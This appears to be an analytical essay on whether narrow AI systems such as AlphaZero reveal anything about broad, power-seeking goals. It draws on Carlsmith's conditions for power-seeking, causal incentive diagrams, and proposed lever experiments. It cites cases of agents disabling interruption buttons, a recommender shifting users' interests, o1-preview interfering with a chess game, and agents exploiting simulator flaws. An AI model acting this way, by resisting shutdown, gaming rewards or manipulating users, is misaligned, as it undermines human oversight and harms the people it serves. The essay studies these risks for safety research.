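A little algebra makes the point exact. Let R be the result of the game and W the number of processors the program will have next year. A program that cares about both chooses the move *a* with the highest

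E[R | a] + λE[W | a]

where λ is the weight it puts on processors. If no legal move affects W, then E[W | a] is the same number, w, for every move. The second term adds λw to every score and cannot change their order. For instance, if one move has an expected result of 0.60 and another 0.55, and λw is 5, the totals are 5.60 and 5.55. The program plays the first move whether λ is 100, zero or −100. A program that craves processors, one that is indifferent to them and one that hates them would all play the same game.

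The assumption that no legal move affects W is not strictly true. Some positions lead to larger searches, which use more memory, and an operating system that runs out of memory may shut down other programs. In principle, a chess program could learn to prefer positions that free up memory in this way. AlphaZero had little opportunity to learn this because it ran a fixed number of simulations per move in training. Still, moves are also physical events in a computer, and their effects depend on details that the rules of chess leave out.

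The behaviour of chess programs is consistent with both narrow and wider goals, so it gives us no reason to expect that a chess program would keep trying to win if it could act in the wider world, or that it wouldn't. The post bases its more reassuring conclusion on a separate argument about training, that any neurons devoted to the real world would be wasted in a network scored only on chess moves. That argument may well be right, but it does not rely on how chess programs have behaved.

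One of the post's other claims is weaker, because it treats chess programs as ignoring options they never had. In the discussion below the post, the author argues that "trying to win" describes these programs badly, since they ignore many real-world actions that would help them win, "and not for a lack of intelligence". AlphaZero, for example, had no way to bribe an opponent or buy a faster machine.

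### The dispute about Stockfish

The post was a response to *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. The essay uses the chess engine Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour. An opponent can't make Stockfish go easy on them. If someone blocks its plan, it finds another, and it anticipates obstacles many moves ahead. MIRI means only that Stockfish persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, not that it has desires or feelings.

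Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "want" in much the same way in their book about the dangers of superhuman AI. *Learning to Want*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that an AI wants something in this sense if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes and adapts when circumstances change. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want.

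These definitions fit Stockfish and AlphaZero well, but they concern how persistently a system pursues an outcome, not how much that outcome covers. Stockfish can persistently pursue a win in the current game without taking the next one into account.

A MIRI staff member who worked on the essay replied to the post that they had never heard anyone say that enough optimisation would make a chess program dangerous. According to the staff member, chess systems do pursue goals but are safe because "they have a very small action space". People can list every possible output in advance and check that none is harmful, which is impossible for a general system. The staff member guessed that the vast majority of theorem-proving programs are also safe, though the details matter.

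However, the number of actions a system can choose from is a poor guide to its safety. A system that can only press a button or leave it alone has two options, but the button might launch a missile. A language model picks each word fragment from a list of perhaps 100,000, only about 20 times as long as AlphaZero's list of chess moves, yet those fragments can form messages and computer programs with almost any effect. AlphaZero's moves are harmless because they can affect so little, and the short list mainly makes this easy to check.

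During the exchange, the post's author came to think that the right criterion is how narrow the training is, rather than the number of outputs. On this view, developers could train a language model to play excellent chess without giving it any desire to win, because the training would reward only good moves.

Both explanations fit AlphaZero, which had narrow training and can take only harmless actions. They make different predictions about a system with narrow training but a wide range of possible actions, so no number of ordinary chess games can show which is right.

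### Planners without strategic awareness

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument that advanced AI systems would seek power because power helps with almost any objective. He thinks this argument applies to systems that meet certain conditions, two of which describe more precisely what the specialists lack.

Carlsmith defines agentic planning as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. He counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners. His definition does not require long-term objectives or particular opportunities to act in the world, and a system that plans only a single action can meet it. Thermostats and balls rolling downhill do not meet it, because they do not use a model to choose between outcomes.

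The other condition is strategic awareness. A planner has it if the models it plans with are broad enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the models would let the system predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

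AlphaGo fails this test because, in Carlsmith's words, "its models are limited to the Go board". AlphaZero fails for the same reason. It looks ahead using the rules of the game, so its search can't include outcomes such as gaining computing power or being shut down. MuZero learns its own model, but that model predicts only rewards, values and policies for one game at a time, so it can't represent an operator who is about to end the experiment.

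AlphaFold meets neither condition. It doesn't choose actions for their results, and Carlsmith lists protein classification among the tasks that don't seem to need agentic planning or strategic awareness, at least at current levels of performance.

Carlsmith's conditions help to explain why people draw such different lessons from AlphaZero. The argument that planners seek power is about planners that know what power would do for them. AlphaZero has no such knowledge, so it fails the second condition and cannot refute the argument, however well it plans. It can still look like a fair test because it is clearly a superhuman planner. A language model may have the opposite shortcoming. It may know about the world but not use that knowledge in making plans, which Carlsmith also requires.

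### How much a clean record is worth

We can put numbers on the objection. Let N be the hypothesis that a system's goals are narrow and B the hypothesis that they are broad. Let s be the probability that broad goals would have shown by now, and assume that narrow goals always leave a clean record. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the clean record is under one hypothesis than under the other:

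P(clean | N) / P(clean | B) = 1 / (1 − s)

To update a belief, we multiply the odds by this ratio. Starting from even odds, the probability that the goals are narrow becomes

P(N | clean) = 1 / (2 − s)

If the system has no way to show broad goals, s is zero, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. If broad goals would have shown 5% of the time, the ratio is about 1.05 and the probability rises to 51%. If they would have shown 80% of the time, the ratio is 5 and the probability rises to 83%.

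Several conditions must all hold for a goal to show, so s is often smaller than it first appears. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a usable channel, a 40% chance that it would use the channel if it had broad goals, and a 25% chance that somebody would notice. Multiplying these gives an s of 5%.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, but that number matters only if the program had some action in those games that could have revealed a broad goal. If each game had an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing one, we would almost certainly have seen it. If the program has no suitable action in the first game, it has none in later games either, and the chance stays at zero however many games it plays. Studying more specialist systems does not help either, unless some of them have ways of revealing a broad goal that the others lack.

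A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves confidence unchanged, so somebody who was 90% confident that AlphaZero's goals were narrow before it played a game should still be 90% confident afterwards. The objection removes one argument for narrow goals but gives no reason to suspect broad ones.

The value of s also depends on the goal in question. A preference for long games could show in play, because a program can delay checkmate. If the preference were strong, it would probably have produced a recognisable pattern of delays, so s might be 80%. For a preference about processors, the same games would give an s close to zero. The objection is therefore much stronger against claims that AlphaZero has no goal except winning than against claims about its goals within a game.

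### Evidence from the design

One reply to the objection is that we also know what training rewarded and what the systems' actions could affect. We know these things whether or not a broad goal would have shown in the systems' behavior.

Causal influence diagrams make this reasoning precise. They show an agent's decision, its reward and the other relevant facts as points, with arrows from each point to those it directly affects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to work out which facts an agent has a reason to control.

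Let U be the agent's reward and X some fact, such as the speed of its processor. Let X_d be the value X would have if the agent made decision d. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X if, for every best policy, there is some d for which

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

The left-hand side is the expected reward if X changes to the value it would have under decision d while the agent's actual decision affects everything else as before. If this change to X alters the expected reward, controlling X is a means to reward.

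Suppose a chess robot can pull a lever to get a faster processor. It wins 90% of its games with the fast processor and 60% with the slow one, and each win is worth 1. The best policy is to pull the lever, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. If we set the speed to what it would have been without pulling, the expected reward falls to 0.6. This difference means the robot has an incentive to control the speed.

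If we disconnect the lever, the speed is the same whatever the robot does, and both numbers are 0.6. If we leave the lever connected but reward the robot only for a game it has already finished, the speed cannot affect the reward, and the numbers are again equal. In both cases the incentive disappears. Everitt and colleagues prove in general that a diagram allows a control incentive on X only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the reward.

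*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) notes that a chess program often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. The program would also benefit if the opponent resigned at once, but it has no control incentive over the resignation if it can't bring it about. Similarly, extra processors would improve AlphaZero's later moves, but no causal path leads from its choice of move to the number of processors, so it has no control incentive to add them.

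The chain can also break between X and the reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and earns reward when the user clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, and some opinions make clicks more likely, so the system has an incentive to change them. The designers could instead reward it for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts would still affect the user's opinions, but changing those opinions would no longer raise the reward. Similarly, AlphaFold's predictions influence which experiments laboratories do, but in training it was scored against structures that laboratories had already measured.

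This is much better evidence about AlphaZero than its clean record is. It explains why training did not push AlphaZero towards acquiring processors, and engineers could have worked it out before AlphaZero played any games.

The method describes agents that follow a best policy, but real networks often do not, as when Leela's network discards winning sacrifices. It also covers only one decision at a time, unless someone specifies how the agent will make its later decisions. A chain of arrows means that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or whether it exists in a particular case. The method also depends on someone drawing the right arrows, and Layzell would not have drawn one from the computers across the laboratory to his circuits' scores.

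A more basic limit is that the diagrams describe what increases reward in a given environment, but a trained network may generalise in ways that its training never rewarded. The agent that went to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin is an example. So AlphaZero's design gives us good reason to think that training did not favour a goal about processors. It also gives us some reason to think that no such goal arose by accident, because AlphaZero lacked the information to form one. It gives us much less reason to expect narrow goals in a system that knows about processors and can get them.

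### When the missing channel is the safeguard

Another reply is that specialists indeed had no way to show wider goals, but that this is good news. Someone who wants a strong Go program doesn't need to know what it would do with a bank account, because a program that can only place stones is safe to use whether its goals are narrow or broad. On this view, developers should aim for the limit that the critics describe.

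The MIRI staff member more or less agrees about chess. The post goes further and suggests that a safe theorem prover could help researchers work out how to align more general systems. This is a reasonable hope, because if a prover's only output is a proof and an independent program checks it, people can use the result without trusting the prover's motives.

But this kind of safety depends on the whole arrangement, including the system's inputs and outputs, and not only on its goals. If engineers give the system a new action, they have to assess it again, because they can learn little from its old record about how it will use that action. A chess network would probably do nothing interesting with a network connection, because it has learned nothing about such connections, while a system that learned from text might do a great deal with one.

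However, many jobs need the channels that make a system harder to check. An assistant that cannot send messages is safer than one that can, but less useful. Carlsmith expects specialised systems to remain common, since they suit many tasks and carry fewer risks. He also gives reasons to expect pressure toward more general systems, including that planning and knowledge of the wider world help with much of the work people want AI to do. The reply therefore supports building specialists where they are enough, but not the prediction that a general system will be safe because AlphaZero was.

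### The cases compared

The systems discussed so far differ a great deal in the channels they had, so their records bear on different questions.

| System | Actions | Inputs | Representations | What its record can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero at chess | Legal moves | Last eight positions and a few counts | Threats, plans and the likely result | Preferences about how a game goes |
| MuZero at Atari games | Joystick actions | Recent screens and actions | Mostly what helps to predict the score | Preferences within the game program, including a taste for bugs |
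| MuZero at video compression | A number from 0 to 255 for each frame | Statistics about the video | Quality and size of the compressed video | Gaps between the reward and what viewers care about |
| AlphaFold 2 | None, only a prediction | A protein's sequence, its relatives and some known structures | Protein shapes and patterns of evolution | How well its accuracy extends to unusual proteins |
| Evolved radio circuits | Any connections between ten transistors | Any signal that reached the board | None | Selection can exploit an outside influence that nobody planned for |
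| Hide-and-seek agents | Moving, grabbing and locking objects | The simulated area | Enough to use tools in one game | Use of simulator flaws to raise the score |
| o1-preview against Stockfish | Anything the command line allowed | Instructions and the state of the game | Extensive knowledge of computers | Willingness to interfere when told to win from a poor position |

None of the systems in the table combines AlphaZero's narrow training with knowledge of a useful option outside its game.

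### A lever outside the game

Researchers could build such a system by giving a strong chess program two extra actions between moves. One would pull a lever that doubles the amount of search the program can do in its next game. The other would pull a dummy lever that does nothing. An extra input would show the position of both levers.

The researchers would then train two groups of networks. In one group, training would score the current game and the next one together, so pulling the real lever would earn reward. In the other, the lever would work the same way, but training would score each decision only by the result of the current game. Both groups would also learn to predict how much search the next game will allow. Without this step, networks in the second group might leave the lever alone because they had never learned what it does.

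Finally, the researchers would freeze the networks' parameters and compare how often the networks pull each lever, including in situations unlike those in training. If training determines how far a goal reaches, only networks from the first group should prefer the real lever. If skill at chess tends to bring a general interest in winning, networks from the second group should prefer it too, although they were never rewarded for pulling it. The first group also serves as a check on the test, because if even those networks showed no preference, the result for the second group would mean little.

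The strength of the evidence depends on how many networks the researchers train from scratch, because a million games by one network show only that network's disposition. Suppose that 30% of the networks in the second group would favour the real lever if chess training does produce broad goals. The probability that none of ten networks does so is then 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Starting from even odds, that result would raise the probability of narrow goals to about 97%.

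*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports experiments that resemble this test but use very simple learners. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current and previous choices.

- If it cooperated last time, it now gets 0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating.
- If it defected last time, it now gets −0.5 for defecting and −1 for cooperating.

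Defecting always earns an agent 0.5 more immediately but lowers its reward on the next turn by 1, so the agent can improve its own future reward by cooperating. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per turn, and one that always cooperates averages 0.

Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to maximise only the immediate reward. With a standard learning method, the agents almost never settled on cooperation. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned only from the same immediate reward, but with large populations the agents often cooperated. An agent that had cooperated on the previous turn scored better on the current one, so the outer loop tended to copy cooperators.

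A second experiment, on prediction, gave similar results. The learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. If it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first became perfectly predictable on the next turn. A prediction of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the average squared error for the second number, so this trick lowers total error over time if it removes more than that from the error for the first. Learners given ordinary training almost never learned the trick, while those trained with the outer loop often did.

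Even without an outer loop, a narrow objective did not always produce narrow behavior. Krueger and colleagues trained an agent with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so most of its data came from cooperation after cooperation, which earned 0, and defection after defection, which earned −0.5. This led it to wrongly estimate that cooperating earned more.

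These results support the view that what training selects for matters more than whether a system has the means to pursue wider goals. They also show that this selection depends on more than the reward, because changing the learning method changed how far ahead the agents' behaviour reached. Developers who want a narrow system therefore need to check the whole training process. Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of cooperation went to another agent. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news service, where the outer loop made the recommender change its users' interests faster and further.

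Each agent in the cooperation test had a single adjustable number and no knowledge of what it was doing. The test can therefore show what training favours, but not whether a skilled planner would recognise a means of influence that had never brought it reward and decide to use it.

Other researchers have given simple agents ways to affect their own shutdown. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a grid in which an agent may be interrupted on its way to a goal, and can step on a button that disables the interruption. Using the button leads to the highest reward, so an agent with an ordinary goal has a reason to resist being stopped. Whether it learns to do so depends partly on the learning method. According to the paper, Q-learning is indifferent to this kind of interruption, because it learns the value of actions without assuming that the agent will keep behaving as it did in training.

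*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a more recent experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose agents could press buttons to make a game last longer. The researchers designed a reward that trains agents to perform well in a game of any given length without preferring one length to another. They measured this neutrality as

−Σ_l P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's game has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, one that picks the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always picks it scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness.

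Cullen and colleagues rewarded neutrality directly, so their result shows that developers can train away a preference for longer games when they try to. A chess program with an unrewarded lever would test whether such a preference appears when developers neither encourage nor discourage it. The experiment need not be very expensive, because Leela Chess Zero's software is open source and its developers trained their odds-game networks on a small fraction of the number of games AlphaZero played.
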